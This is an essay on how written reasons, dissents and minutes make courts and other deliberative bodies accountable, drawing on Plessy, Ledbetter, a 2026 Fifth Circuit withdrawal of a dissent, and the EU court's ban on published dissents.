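# Published Reasons, Dissents and Minutes as the Accountability Record of Deliberative Bodies

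## What a published record of a decision is for

Courts, government agencies, parliaments, central banks and citizens' assemblies (bodies of residents, usually drawn by lot, who study a question and recommend an answer) decide as groups, and most of them publish a record of how and why they decided. This record may be written reasons, a dissent by an outvoted member, a list of votes, the minutes or transcript of a meeting, or a report. People outside the room can use it to examine the decision, challenge it and sometimes get it changed years later. Lawyers have long argued about whether a record can still serve these purposes when the reasons in it are not the ones that produced the decision. AI systems give that argument a new form because they can write a fluent justification for almost any output.

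Suppose a baker asks a town's planning committee for a permit to turn a garage on a narrow lane into a bakery. The committee hears her, discusses the application in private and sends her a one-sentence letter refusing the permit. She does not know whether the members objected to the delivery vans, the smell, the early hours or the shopfront, and each objection would call for a different new application. If she appeals, she must argue against every objection she can imagine. The appeal body has no reasoning to test, so it can only hear the whole application afresh or trust the committee. When a coffee roaster applies for a permit on the same lane two years later, a committee with new members cannot tell whether the earlier refusal has any bearing on his case.

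Now suppose that the committee publishes a notice explaining that it refused the permit because vans unloading at the bakery would block a lane that fire engines need. The notice also records the four-to-three vote and how each member voted. One of the three adds a dissent, arguing that the fire service had seen the plans and raised no objection, and that requiring vans to unload in the yard behind would have kept the lane clear anyway. The baker can redraw her plans to use the yard, or she can appeal and submit the fire service's letter. The appeal body can then check one factual claim and consider whether the committee overlooked a milder remedy. The later committee can apply the same reason to the roaster, or drop it if the town has since widened the lane, and the dissent gives it arguments for deciding the other way.

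A published record of a decision has three uses, each with different requirements. The first is scrutiny, in which outsiders read the record and check it. This requires little more than publication. The second is contesting the decision before a forum, which is a person or body to whom the decision-maker must answer. The forum needs the power to question the decision or set it aside, and the record must give reasons specific enough to be wrong. The third is revision of the decision or the rule behind it. A successor body may make this change long after the time for an appeal has run out, so the record must be preserved where others can find it.

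### Answering to a forum

Accountability is the usual word for what connects these uses, though the public administration scholar Mark Bovens thinks it has become so popular that it resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) proposes a narrower meaning, a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify to the forum what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because without them the actor is merely supplying information. A minister may have to resign, an official may lose their reputation, or the forum may block or amend the decision. The consequences need not be punishments, since ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. Someone other than the forum may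 impose them, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

Under this definition, transparency alone is not accountability. If the planning committee posted its notice on a website and nobody had a right to question it, the town could scrutinize the decision but could not hold the committee to account. The definition also leaves out part of what a record can do. A later committee that adopts the old dissent changes the decision without calling anyone to account, and the members who refused the bakery may have left office by then.

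In *Soulemezis v Dudley (Holdings) Pty Ltd* (1987), Justice McHugh, then on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, named three purposes of giving reasons for a judicial decision. Reasons let the parties see how far the judge understood and accepted their arguments, and what the decision rests on. They expose the decision to scrutiny by appeal courts and the public. They also let people work out how judges will probably decide similar cases. *The Constitutional Duty to Give Reasons for Judicial Decisions* (Beck, 2017) takes up these purposes in arguing that Australian judges must always give reasons.

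Even a winning party may want to know the reasons for a decision. In MinnPost's *Why judges write opinions* (2014), a lawyer recalls a dispute in Indiana over who should pay tens of millions of dollars to clean up a polluted industrial site. The judge had plainly read the briefs and questioned the lawyers at the hearing. He then granted the motion to dismiss the lawyer's client in a one-line order, and nobody in the case could tell which arguments he had accepted. The lawyer blames the judge's lack of law clerks. The other parties could not learn from the order how the same judge might treat their own arguments.

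According to Beck, the duty to give reasons began as a support for appeals, because it is hard to appeal a judgment without knowing the reasons for it. Australian courts later extended the duty to decisions that nobody can appeal. In 2011 the High Court of Australia struck down a state law that allowed a judge to declare an organisation criminal without explaining why. However, the same court had held in 1986 that administrators have no common law duty to give reasons, so people are entitled to them only where a statute says so. Kochan (2026) writes in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving* that no American law requires Congress, the courts or, for the most part, the President to give reasons, and that much of the practice rests on custom and public expectation.

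Elected officials answer to voters, but Staszewski (2009), in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, argues that elections cannot hold them accountable for particular decisions. Most voters know little about how their representatives voted, and they rely on cues, such as a familiar name or the state of the economy, that are too coarse to convey approval of any one policy. Fear of the voters can even lead a representative to vote against what most of them want. Staszewski imagines a member of Congress who would ban a certain abortion procedure only with an exception for the mother's health, apparently the majority view. She might still have voted for the 2003 federal ban, which had no such exception, because an opponent could have attacked a no vote in the next campaign.

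Staszewski therefore wants officials to be accountable through reasons as well as elections, by publicly explaining their decisions in terms that people with quite different interests could reasonably accept. This should help before a decision is made, because officials who will have to justify a choice in terms of the public good have reason to drop the more self-serving options early. It should also help afterwards, because citizens, courts and other officials can challenge the explanation at any time, not only at elections. Officials also owe this duty to people whom elections leave out, including foreigners and future generations.

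But officials can invent public-spirited reasons, and a duty to give reasons rewards those who invent them well. Staszewski has two answers. First, critics who would rather judge officials by their deeds assume that elections let voters do so, an assumption he has already rejected. Second, everyone remains free to disbelieve an insincere explanation and challenge the decision. The second answer works only where somebody can bring a challenge. Staszewski bases accountability on persuasion rather than the power to punish, so a minister in a country with no independent court or legislature could meet his demand for reasons and still fail Bovens's test completely.

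### Why a reason reaches beyond its case

McHugh's third purpose, guidance about later cases, depends on a feature of reasons that the legal scholar Frederick Schauer analysed in a 1995 article, *Giving Reasons*, and returned to in his book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). A reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. In *Knight v. Kaiser Co.* (1957), a father claimed that the sand pile under which his son had suffocated was an "attractive nuisance", a legal label for hazards that draw children in. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim by explaining why sand piles in general do not qualify, so its reasoning also applied to every other sand pile in the state.

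Schauer argues that this generality creates a commitment. Other people rely on the reason, much as they rely on a promise, and whoever gave it is bound to follow it in later cases unless something outweighs it. If the planning committee now lets a car repair shop with twice as many vans open on the same lane, the baker can cite the notice to challenge that decision. With only the one-sentence letter, she could not have shown that the two results were inconsistent.

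Courts do break such commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court ruled that state courts could not enforce clauses in property deeds that barred sales to buyers of certain races, because enforcement would make private discrimination an act of the state. The same reasoning would have covered racially motivated wills, contracts and trespass complaints, but the Court proved unwilling to apply it that far. In later cases about the removal of sit-in demonstrators, it avoided mentioning *Shelley*. The published reason did not bind the Court, but it gave critics a fixed text to compare with the later decisions.

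Schauer thinks courts are sometimes silent because giving a reason commits them. A court that gives a broad reason partly decides future cases whose facts it cannot foresee, so it may keep its reasons narrow out of caution rather than laziness. An outsider reading a thin record often cannot tell whether the court was being cautious or evasive.

### Reasons that justify and reasons that operate

The discussion so far has assumed that the bakery notice gives the real reason for refusing the permit. The vans are a justifying reason, meaning that they count in favour of refusal whether or not any member thought about them. An operative reason is one that produced the decision, so that without it the result might have been different. Suppose that the four members in the majority wanted to protect an older bakery round the corner from competition, and would have refused the permit on a wide boulevard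 too. The vans would still count in favour of refusal, but they would not have produced it. Giving them as the explanation would be a rationalization, a reason given for a decision that it did not produce. The four need not be lying, since people can convince themselves that they are concerned about fire engines.

Group decisions add a complication, because members can reach the same result for different reasons. Suppose instead that two of the four worried about vans, one disliked the smell, and the fourth owed the rival baker a favour. The vote was four to three, so a single switched vote would have granted the permit, and each of the three considerations therefore affected the result. The notice mentions only the vans, which moved two of the seven members. Schauer cites a related difficulty, that twelve people would have to agree on a common set of reasons, as one ground for letting juries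 keep theirs to themselves.

The American Legal Realists held that judges commonly sense the right outcome first and then look for legal support. Schauer considers much of this conventional wisdom and concludes that many judicial opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid. He notes that even orthodox judges speak of judgments that "will not write", which suggests that the outcome came first. The phrase also implies that judges sometimes fail to find the support they look for. If so, the duty to write can stop a decision even when the writing does not describe how the judge reached it. How much writing changes what judges do is an empirical question, and Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that several studies have tested its effect on judges' biases.

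A rationalization is of some use to the baker. She can refute the claim about fire engines without knowing whether anyone believed it, and she can hold later committees to it. But she cannot learn about the rival baker from the notice, and if she wins her appeal, members who still want to protect him may refuse her again on a new ground. She also suffers an injury that doesn't depend on the result. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whom Kochan quotes, argues that authority without reasons treats a person as a mere object of political power and not as someone with rational capacities of her own, and a pretext does little to repair that.

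### Who writes the record, and when

Whether a record can serve as evidence of the reasons a body actually acted on depends a good deal on who wrote it and when. Practice varies between institutions, but the main kinds of record are usually produced as follows.

| Record | Who writes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | A member of the majority, or staff writing in the body's name | After the members have reached a result, and usually before they announce it |
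| Dissent | An outvoted member | Alongside the opinion, often with a draft of it to hand |
| Minutes | A secretary or other staff; those who took part usually approve the text | After the meeting |
| Transcript | A stenographer, or someone working from a recording | During the meeting or soon after; publication can lag by years |
| Assembly report | The chair or secretariat, from the members' votes and discussions | After the final vote |

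Whoever writes an opinion already knows which result it has to support, so the opinion is a good source for the reasons that justify the result but a weaker guide to the reasons that led to it. A transcript records people arguing while the outcome is still open, but speakers who expect strangers to read their words may save their frank arguments for private conversation. Minutes are reviewed by the people whose conduct they describe. The timing of reasons also matters in American law, where courts generally refuse to uphold an agency's decision on grounds that the agency gave only afterwards.

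Five questions bring out these differences, and they apply as well to a central bank's minutes as to a judgment or to a text that a machine has drafted:

1. Who wrote the record?
2. When did they write it, relative to the decision?
3. Does it show disagreement?
4. Who could use it to challenge the decision, and before which forum?
5. What changed as a result?

The last question is the hardest to answer. A court may overturn a decision years after a dissent urged it to, but the dissent may have had little influence, because new judges, new facts or an election can also cause a reversal. Crediting the record requires some sign that the people who made the change had read it and used it.

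## Dissents that were later adopted: Plessy v. Ferguson and Ledbetter v. Goodyear

A dissent's influence on a later change is easier to trace than that of most records, because its author states the rule that the majority should have adopted. The position of the American dissent in Plessy was adopted after 58 years and that of the dissent in Ledbetter after 20 months, and the evidence that the dissent influenced the change is much better for Ledbetter.

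### Harlan's attack on the premise in Plessy

In 1890 Louisiana required its railways to provide "equal but separate" coaches for white and Black passengers. To challenge the law in court, a citizens' committee in New Orleans arranged for volunteers to break it. According to Annenberg Classroom, the first volunteer boarded a train for Alabama in February 1892 and announced his race from a seat in the white coach. His prosecution failed because the state's supreme court ruled that Louisiana could not apply the law to passengers crossing state lines. Homer Plessy then sat in the white coach of a train travelling within Louisiana, and his case went to the US Supreme Court. In May 1896 the Court upheld the law by seven votes to one, with one justice not taking part.

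The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws, so Justice Henry Brown, writing for the majority, had to explain how a state could separate passengers by race and still treat them equally. He denied that enforced separation marked Black people as inferior. If they thought it did, he wrote, this was "solely because the colored race chooses to put that construction upon it". The rest of his reasoning depended on this premise, because if separation marked one group as inferior, identical coaches could not make the treatment equal, and the state could not defend the law as a reasonable measure for passengers' comfort.

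Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, wrote that everyone knew Louisiana had passed the law to keep Black passengers out of white coaches and not the other way round. He thus accused the legislature of rationalizing exclusion as a concern for passengers' comfort. Plessy's lawyer, Albion Tourgée, had pointed to an exception in the law that supported this reading. A nurse could ride in the other race's coach while looking after a child, so a Black woman could sit among white passengers if she was there as a servant.

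Harlan also argued that the majority's reasoning would let a town make white and Black citizens walk on opposite sides of the street, or let a state separate Protestant passengers from Catholic ones. Brown replied to examples of this kind that every regulation had to be reasonable, but he judged reasonableness partly by a community's established customs, and segregation was becoming one of them. The best-known sentence of Harlan's dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) is "Our Constitution is color-blind, and neither knows nor tolerates classes among citizens." He predicted that the decision would do as much harm as *Dred Scott* (1857), in which the Court had ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens.

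The same passage begins with a prediction that the white race would remain dominant "for all time" if it kept to its heritage and to constitutional liberty. Elsewhere, in lines reprinted in Milestone Documents' *Plessy v. Ferguson*, Harlan complained that Black citizens could not ride with white citizens but a Chinese passenger could, even though the law barred Chinese people from citizenship. He was defending equality among citizens before the law, and his argument offered little to people who could not legally become citizens.

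### From Plessy to Brown

The decision attracted little public notice at first, according to Teaching American History's *Plessy v. Ferguson*, and for about fifty years the dissent had almost no effect on policy or the courts. Harlan himself did not take its reasoning very far. Three years later, in *Cumming v. Richmond County Board of Education*, he wrote the unanimous opinion that let a Georgia county close its only public high school for Black pupils while still funding high schools for white pupils.

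Lawyers for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) revived the dissent when they set out to overturn *Plessy*. Constance Baker Motley, who worked on the cases under Thurgood Marshall, recalled in a 1991 tribute that he read passages from it aloud when he was discouraged. She believed that every major brief the team filed before *Brown* had quoted Harlan. Their 1953 brief in *Brown v. Board of Education* contains the sentence "That the Constitution is color blind is our dedicated belief."

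The Supreme Court did not cite Harlan's dissent in its 1954 opinion in *Brown*. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for all nine justices, found that segregation gives Black children a sense of inferiority that harms their learning. He added, as quoted by Teaching American History, "Any language in Plessy v. Ferguson contrary to this finding is rejected." This overturned the premise Harlan had attacked, but on different grounds. Harlan had argued that a state may not sort citizens by race at all, whereas Warren relied on the importance of public education in modern life and on psychological studies of children. Warren's opinion covered only public schools. The Court dealt with segregated transport, the subject of *Plessy*, in 1956, when it struck down bus segregation in Montgomery, Alabama.

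Warren may have left Harlan out for a tactical reason. He had told his colleagues that he wanted a short opinion that accused nobody, and Harlan's language was accusatory. Even if that explains the missing citation, it doesn't show that Harlan persuaded anyone on the Court. Other influences are easier to document. The NAACP had already won cases about segregated graduate schools, most of the justices had joined the Court since the late 1930s, and the Justice Department had warned them that segregation was damaging the country's reputation abroad. There is good evidence that the dissent shaped the lawyers' case, but the evidence that it influenced the justices is circumstantial, since it shows only that they read the briefs that quoted it and reached a compatible result.

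### Ledbetter and the 2009 Act

Lilly Ledbetter worked at a Goodyear tyre plant in Alabama from 1979 to 1998. By the end of 1997 Goodyear was paying her $3,727 a month, while the lowest-paid man in the same job earned $4,286. She sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work, and a jury found in her favour. But employees in her state had only 180 days from the discriminatory act to file a charge with a federal agency, and most of the decisions that had held down her pay were years old.

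In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against Lilly Ledbetter. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, held that the period for filing a discrimination charge began when managers made each pay decision and told her about it. He held that later paycheques carried forward the effects of earlier decisions but were not new acts of discrimination, unless someone had intended to discriminate when issuing them. He said the Court had to apply the deadline as Congress had written it, and that Congress had chosen a short one to get disputes settled quickly.

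Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the dissent for the four justices in the minority and, unusually, summarized it aloud in the courtroom. She argued that the majority had treated unequal pay like a dismissal or a refused promotion, which an employee notices at once. A pay gap usually grows through a series of small raises, and many employers keep salaries secret, so a worker may have no reason to complain until it is far too late to challenge the first decisions. Under the majority's rule, an employer whose decision went unchallenged for 180 days could keep paying the lower wage for the rest of the worker's career. Ginsburg would have treated every unequal paycheque as a fresh violation, and she cited a 1986 case about race and pay in support. She ended by writing that "the ball is in Congress' court" and noting that in 1991 Congress had passed a law to undo several narrow readings of Title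 VII.

The House of Representatives passed a bill to reverse the ruling that July. It stalled in the Senate in April 2008, when supporters won 56 of the 60 votes needed to end debate. After the elections that November, the Senate passed the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act by 61 to 36 and the House by 250 to 177, and President Obama signed it on 29 January 2009. Under the Act, a violation occurs when an employer adopts a discriminatory pay decision, when an employee becomes subject to it, and each time the employer pays wages that result from it. The last of these was the rule Ginsburg had proposed. The Act's opening findings criticize the Supreme Court's decision by name. Congress backdated the Act to the day before that decision, but Ledbetter never received any money from Goodyear for her claim.

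The path from Ginsburg's Ledbetter dissent to a statute is short and easy to follow. She told Congress which reading of the law to reject and supplied the alternative, and members quoted her when they argued for the bill. But the dissent was not enough by itself. Senators already had it when the bill failed in April 2008, and the bill passed in January 2009 because of the election in between.

The change Ginsburg sought in her *Ledbetter* dissent was easier to make than the one Harlan wanted in *Plessy*. *Ledbetter* interpreted a statute, which Congress can amend by an ordinary vote. Because *Plessy* interpreted the Constitution, undoing it required either a constitutional amendment or a Court willing to reverse itself.

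### What a dissent adds to the record

A justice writing for the majority has no interest in drawing attention to the opinion's weakest step. Someone who read only Alito's opinion might conclude that the words of Title VII left the Court no choice. Ginsburg's dissent identifies the weakest step, the comparison between a pay decision and a dismissal, and shows that four justices with the same briefs and statute would have decided the other way. Congress could therefore see that it was correcting a disputed interpretation, not a drafting error that bound every judge.

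A dissent can also change the majority opinion before either is published, because judges exchange drafts. In a 2010 lecture on dissenting opinions, Ginsburg said that answering Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent made her final opinion opening the Virginia Military Institute to women much better than her first draft. She also described drafting a dissent for herself and one colleague that won over enough of the other justices to become the opinion of the Court. The public sees little of this exchange, and in countries whose courts forbid dissents, it cannot see which arguments the majority had to answer.

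A dissent can flag a case for the Supreme Court, according to a lawyer who follows the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Full Fifth Circuit Overrides Moderate Senior Judges' Rulings*. A panel of three judges hears most appeals, but the court's active judges can vote to rehear a case together. They did this in October 2025, after two panel members had ruled that West Texas A&M University wrongly cancelled a charity drag show. The rehearing gave the full court a chance to adopt the third judge's dissent, as Bloomberg Government's *West Texas A&M Drag Show Ban to Get Full 5th Circuit Rehearing* (2025) noted. Bloomberg Government's *Longtime Fifth Circuit Bulwark Dennis Stops Hearing Cases* reports that the case was dismissed shortly before the hearing, so the full court never decided whether to adopt the dissent.

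Judges dissent less often than they disagree, which Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011) attribute to "dissent aversion" in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*. More than half of Supreme Court cases draw at least one dissent, compared with a few per cent of cases in the federal appeals courts. An appeals judge who dissents has to write an extra opinion and may annoy colleagues who must then revise theirs. The dissenter gains little in return, because later courts rarely cite dissents. Consistent with this account, they found fewer dissents in appeals courts with heavier caseloads. They found more in courts whose judges differed more in ideology, and in courts with more judges, where any two sat together less often. In the Supreme Court, majority opinions were longer when someone dissented. This fits Ginsburg's story about having to answer Scalia, although length alone does not show that an answer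 is good.

A published dissent proves that a court was divided, but a unanimous opinion from a busy appeals court may only mean that the third judge disagreed and decided the case was not worth the trouble of writing a dissent.

### Do dissents correct errors?

Charles Evans Hughes, later Chief Justice, called a dissent an appeal to "the intelligence of a future day", when a later decision might correct the error. *Plessy* and *Ledbetter* seem to support his view, but people remember these dissents because they were later adopted. Most dissents leave the law as it was. The Supreme Court has overruled more than 200 of its own decisions since 1789, while its justices have written many thousands of dissents.

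Counting how many overruled decisions had drawn a dissent would not show whether dissents influence later courts either. Suppose that six in ten of a court's decisions draw a dissent and that its later members overrule decisions at random. About six in ten of the overruled decisions will then have had a dissent, even though the dissents had no influence. It would be more useful to compare how often courts overrule decisions with dissents and unanimous decisions of similar age and subject. Because judges tend to divide over difficult cases, that comparison would still have to separate the influence of the dissent from the difficulty of the case.

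Unanimous courts also make mistakes that nobody on the bench records. In *Pace v. Alabama* (1883) the Supreme Court upheld a law that punished sex outside marriage more severely when the couple were of different races. It reasoned that the law was equal because it gave both partners the same sentence. Harlan joined the opinion, although he would reject a similar argument in *Plessy*. When the Court abandoned *Pace* in 1964, it had no dissent from that case to draw on.

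Later adoption does not prove that a dissent was right, either. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) held that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion, overruling *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). Alito, again writing for the majority, quoted Justice Byron White's charge in his *Roe* dissent that the Court had exercised "raw judicial power", and Scalia's argument in his partial dissent in *Casey* that citizens should settle the question by persuading one another and voting. He also cited *Brown*'s treatment of *Plessy* as a precedent for overruling a grave mistake. The three dissenters in *Dobbs* replied that nothing had changed since *Casey* except the membership of the Court.

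White's dissent therefore had more documented influence than Harlan's, since the Court that adopted it quoted it. Few people believe both men were right about the Constitution merely because later majorities agreed with them. Anyone who thinks Harlan was right and White wrong, or the reverse, has to argue it on the merits. The dissents help by preserving each man's arguments in his own words, and the joint dissent in *Dobbs* does the same for the side opposing White.

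People with opposing views have also relied on Harlan's dissent. Justice Clarence Thomas relied on the "color-blind" sentence in 2023, when he voted with the majority against race-conscious university admissions. Marshall used the same sentence to attack segregation, but later defended such admissions policies as a justice.

### A dissent removed from the current opinion: Woodlands Pride v. Paxton

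In February 2026 two Fifth Circuit judges replaced an opinion that had carried a partial dissent with one that did not.

*Woodlands Pride v. Paxton* concerns a 2023 Texas law against "sexually oriented performances" on public property or in front of children. The governor had announced it as a ban on public drag shows. Five plaintiffs, including the performer Brigitte Bandit, two pride groups and a drag company called 360 Queen, persuaded District Judge David Hittner to block the law that September. On 6 November 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit lifted his order. Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2025) wrote for himself and Judge Leslie Southwick that most of the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to sue over this law, against most of the officials they had named. He sent the rest of the case back to Hittner, who had not weighed the law's unconstitutional applications against its constitutional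 ones as the Supreme Court had required in 2024.

The third judge, James Dennis, agreed that the case should go back and that 360 Queen could sue the state's attorney general. He dissented from most of the other rulings on standing, and accused the majority of ignoring unrebutted testimony and the legislature's stated purpose. He objected in particular to a footnote in which Engelhardt expressed "genuine doubt" that the Constitution protects some of 360 Queen's routines in front of children. Dennis called the footnote gratuitous and said it contradicted settled law and could mislead the judge on remand.

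Within a month, the plaintiffs filed their *Appellees' Petition for Panel Rehearing* (2025), which the ACLU of Texas helped to write. They quoted the observation in Dennis's opinion that Hittner's order still bound two officials who had not appealed. Their main complaint was that the panel had overlooked an independent ground for the order, Hittner's finding that the law was too vague for people to know what it prohibited.

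Dennis took inactive status on 23 February 2026, after just over thirty years on the court (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Two days later, Engelhardt and Southwick denied the petition, withdrew the November opinion and issued a new one. Engelhardt noted in a footnote that Dennis did not participate because he was inactive (*Woodlands Pride, Inc. v. Paxton*, 2026). The remaining two judges could decide the case as a quorum under 28 U.S.C. § 46(d). Comparing the two opinions shows what they changed.

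| | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Engelhardt, Southwick and Dennis | Engelhardt and Southwick |
| Vagueness claim | Not discussed | Discussed in a new paragraph and footnotes |
| Tasks for Hittner | Dismiss some defendants; reconsider the free-speech claim | The same, and reconsider vagueness |
| Footnote expressing "genuine doubt" | Present | Present in the same words |
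| Dennis's partial dissent | Printed after the majority opinion | Absent; a footnote gives its place in the law reports |

In *Fifth Circuit Judges Begin Erasing Dissenting Opinions They Don't Like* (2026), the legal news site Above the Law accused the two judges of purging Dennis's opinion once he had left. It cited an observer, Gabriel Malor, who noted that they had not changed the result and had added very little. *Constitutional Challenge to Texas Law on "Prurient" Drag Shows Sent Back* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reported the new opinion without criticism and mentioned that Dennis had partly dissented from the old one.

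The November opinion remains in the published law reports, and the new footnote points readers to the dissent, so "erasing" overstates what happened. Judge Willett had already used the same formula to withdraw and replace a panel opinion in 2024. The opinion also needed an addition, because the plaintiffs were right that the panel had not mentioned vagueness. A judge who has left cannot vote on a new decision. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the Ninth Circuit could not count the vote of a judge who had died before it issued its decision, since federal judges serve "for life, not for eternity".

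The procedural ground explains why Dennis had no vote in February, but not why his colleagues withdrew the opinion to which his dissent was attached. He had filed the dissent while he was still entitled to, and the quorum statute did not require the withdrawal. His colleagues could have left the November opinion in place and addressed vagueness in a short supplement, and they gave no reason for replacing it entirely. The timing looks bad, but it is also consistent with two judges finishing a pending petition after a colleague's departure, and the published record does not establish their motive.

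Replacing the opinion had practical effects, whatever the motive. The footnote that Dennis attacked is still part of the court's opinion, but his answer to it is attached to the old opinion, which has no legal force. In December the plaintiffs had cited the dissent by page. When they returned to Hittner in July, the ACLU of Texas' *Plaintiffs' Supplemental Brief on Remand* (2026) listed the new opinion among its authorities but not the old one.

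The new text also contains a slip that a dissenter reading the draft might have caught. Because 360 Queen's standing was enough, Engelhardt declined in the body of the opinion to decide whether Bandit and another plaintiff, the entertainment company Extragrams, could sue the attorney general. Yet in a new footnote he stated without qualification that neither of them had standing to claim that the law was vague.

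The law took effect in March and was in force for about five months. Runnels (2026) reported in *Texas' limits on some drag shows found unconstitutional again* that Hittner blocked it again on 25 August 2026. In the *Supplemental Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, he found that all three remaining plaintiffs had standing, which the attorney general no longer disputed, and held that the law was both too broad and too vague. The plaintiffs had secured the second look at vagueness through their petition, and Dennis's dissent played no visible part in it. Hittner also did not share Engelhardt's doubt about the performances, and described those the law affects as constitutionally protected. In a footnote explaining why only two judges had decided the appeal, he recorded that Dennis had taken inactive status, but not that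 he had dissented.

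## Courts that publish no dissents or no reasons

If Dennis had sat on the Court of Justice of the European Union, he could not have published his dissent. The court, in Luxembourg, makes the final rulings on EU law. Each member state nominates one judge, and the judges usually sit in groups of three, five or fifteen. Each group issues a single judgment that all its judges sign, including those who were outvoted, and the text does not show whether anyone disagreed. According to the court's *Following a case*, only the judges take part in the deliberations, which are confidential. Under the court's statute, every new judge swears in open court to keep the deliberations secret.

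The rule is usually defended as protection for the judges, who serve renewable six-year terms. A judge who votes against her home government in an important case may need its support for another term two years later, and keeping her vote secret prevents the government from punishing her for it. During the negotiations to create the court in 1951, the Belgian negotiator Fernand Muûls warned that short renewable terms would leave judges at the mercy of ministers. The Dutch delegation raised the possibility of published dissents, but the other delegations rejected it. Maurice Lagrange, who drafted the court's statute for the French, later recalled that the negotiators created the post of advocate general partly to compensate for the ban.

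In cases that raise a new point of law, an advocate general, who is not one of the judges deciding the case, publishes a reasoned opinion on how the court should rule. The judges then deliberate and are not bound by it. When they reject the advice, readers can compare two reasoned answers to the same question, much as they can with a majority opinion and a dissent. But the advocate general writes first, and so cannot reply to the judgment the way Ginsburg's dissent replied to Alito's majority opinion in *Ledbetter*. Outsiders also cannot tell whether any of the judges agreed with the advice.

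Secrecy may also make judgments easier to accept. *The dilemma of dissent*, published in The Loop, argues that a losing party who learns of a divided vote may doubt that the majority got the law right, but concedes that a majority expecting public criticism may think harder about its opinion. Rasmussen and Rasmussen, in *Comment on Katalin Kelemen*, give more weight to the benefit of criticism. They want the EU to lift its ban on published dissents and expect that doing so would improve the court's judgments. Another drawback of the ban is that it protects a judge who votes for her home government out of loyalty as much as it protects one who votes against it.

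### The judicial trilemma

In 2017 Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued that the designers of every international court face a "judicial trilemma", in which they can fully secure only two of three values. Independence is a judge's freedom to decide on the facts and the law. Accountability is the control that governments keep by deciding whether to reappoint or re-elect a judge. Transparency is the public's ability to see each judge's position.

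The argument depends on judges wanting another term. If a court publishes their votes, governments can reward or punish judges for particular votes when their terms end, and the judges know this while deciding cases. A court's designers can remove the threat by keeping votes secret or by making terms non-renewable.

The EU court keeps its judges' votes secret, so it gives up transparency. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg publishes votes and signed dissents, but since 2010 its judges have served a single nine-year term, so governments cannot threaten to deny them reappointment. The International Court of Justice in The Hague, which hears disputes between states, publishes each judge's vote and lets judges stand for re-election. Dunoff and Pollack argue that this combination puts judicial independence at risk, but they do not claim that the judges give in to the pressure.

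Hiding individual votes does not protect judges from a government that is prepared to punish the court as a whole, as the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) shows. Its members served renewable four-year terms, and its rare dissents were anonymous. Anonymity protects judges in Luxembourg, but each Appellate Body report named the three members who had heard the appeal. In 2016 the United States vetoed a second term for one member, Seung Wha Chang, because of reports he had worked on. The trade lawyer Isabelle Van Damme argues that the veto was a signal to the whole body and had little to do with holding Chang to account. The United States later blocked new appointments as well, and by December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear appeals.

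*Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*, by de Búrca, summarizes five replies, including Van Damme's. Another respondent, Mauricio Guim, tested the theory on Latin American courts and found that design often mattered less than politics. Colombia kept the identities of some criminal judges secret to protect them, but the names leaked. Courts in Costa Rica and Argentina won some independence despite strong formal controls. Gleider Hernández would add a fourth value, the authority of the court as a collective body, which confidentiality helps to maintain.

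Jennifer Hillman, a former member of the Appellate Body, asked whether a dissent has to be signed. For some purposes it does not. Congress could have taken the paycheque rule from an anonymous dissent in *Ledbetter*, because it needed Ginsburg's argument, not her name. If a dissent came unsigned from a large group of judges, governments would find it harder to punish whoever wrote it, and outsiders would still learn that the court was divided and why.

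De Búrca doubts that accountability in this sense should be one of a court's main aims, and considers the quality of the court's reasoning much more important. This sense is also much narrower than Bovens's, since a government that does not reappoint an EU judge, without knowing how she voted, imposes a consequence without having heard any explanation.

### Reasons that no majority holds

When a case has more than one issue, there may be no set of reasons that most of the judges accept. If the court publishes a single judgment, readers will still naturally assume that most of the judges accept its reasons.

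Suppose a restaurant sues a farm for failing to deliver vegetables. The restaurant wins only if the two had a valid contract and the farm breached it. Three judges hear the case.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the farm breach it? | Should the farm pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on the outcome, the farm wins two to one. If they vote on each issue and apply the law to the results, the restaurant wins, because majorities find that there was a valid contract and that the farm breached it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager analysed this conflict, which lawyers call the doctrinal paradox. It arises even though each judge is consistent. Three judges can answer two yes-or-no questions in 64 combinations, and six of these produce the paradox,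 one for each way of assigning the table's three rows to the judges.

Suppose the court must explain the farm's victory in one unsigned text. It can state that there was no valid contract, which only Judge C believes, or that the farm did not breach it, which only Judge B believes. If the text gives the first reason, a hotel that later sues the farm over the same standard contract should lose under that reason, even if the farm admits that it delivered nothing. But Judges A and B both think the contract is valid, so the hotel should win. The drafter could write something vague enough for everyone to sign, but then the hotel would learn nothing from it. Since the EU court publishes no votes, nobody outside can count how often this happens there.

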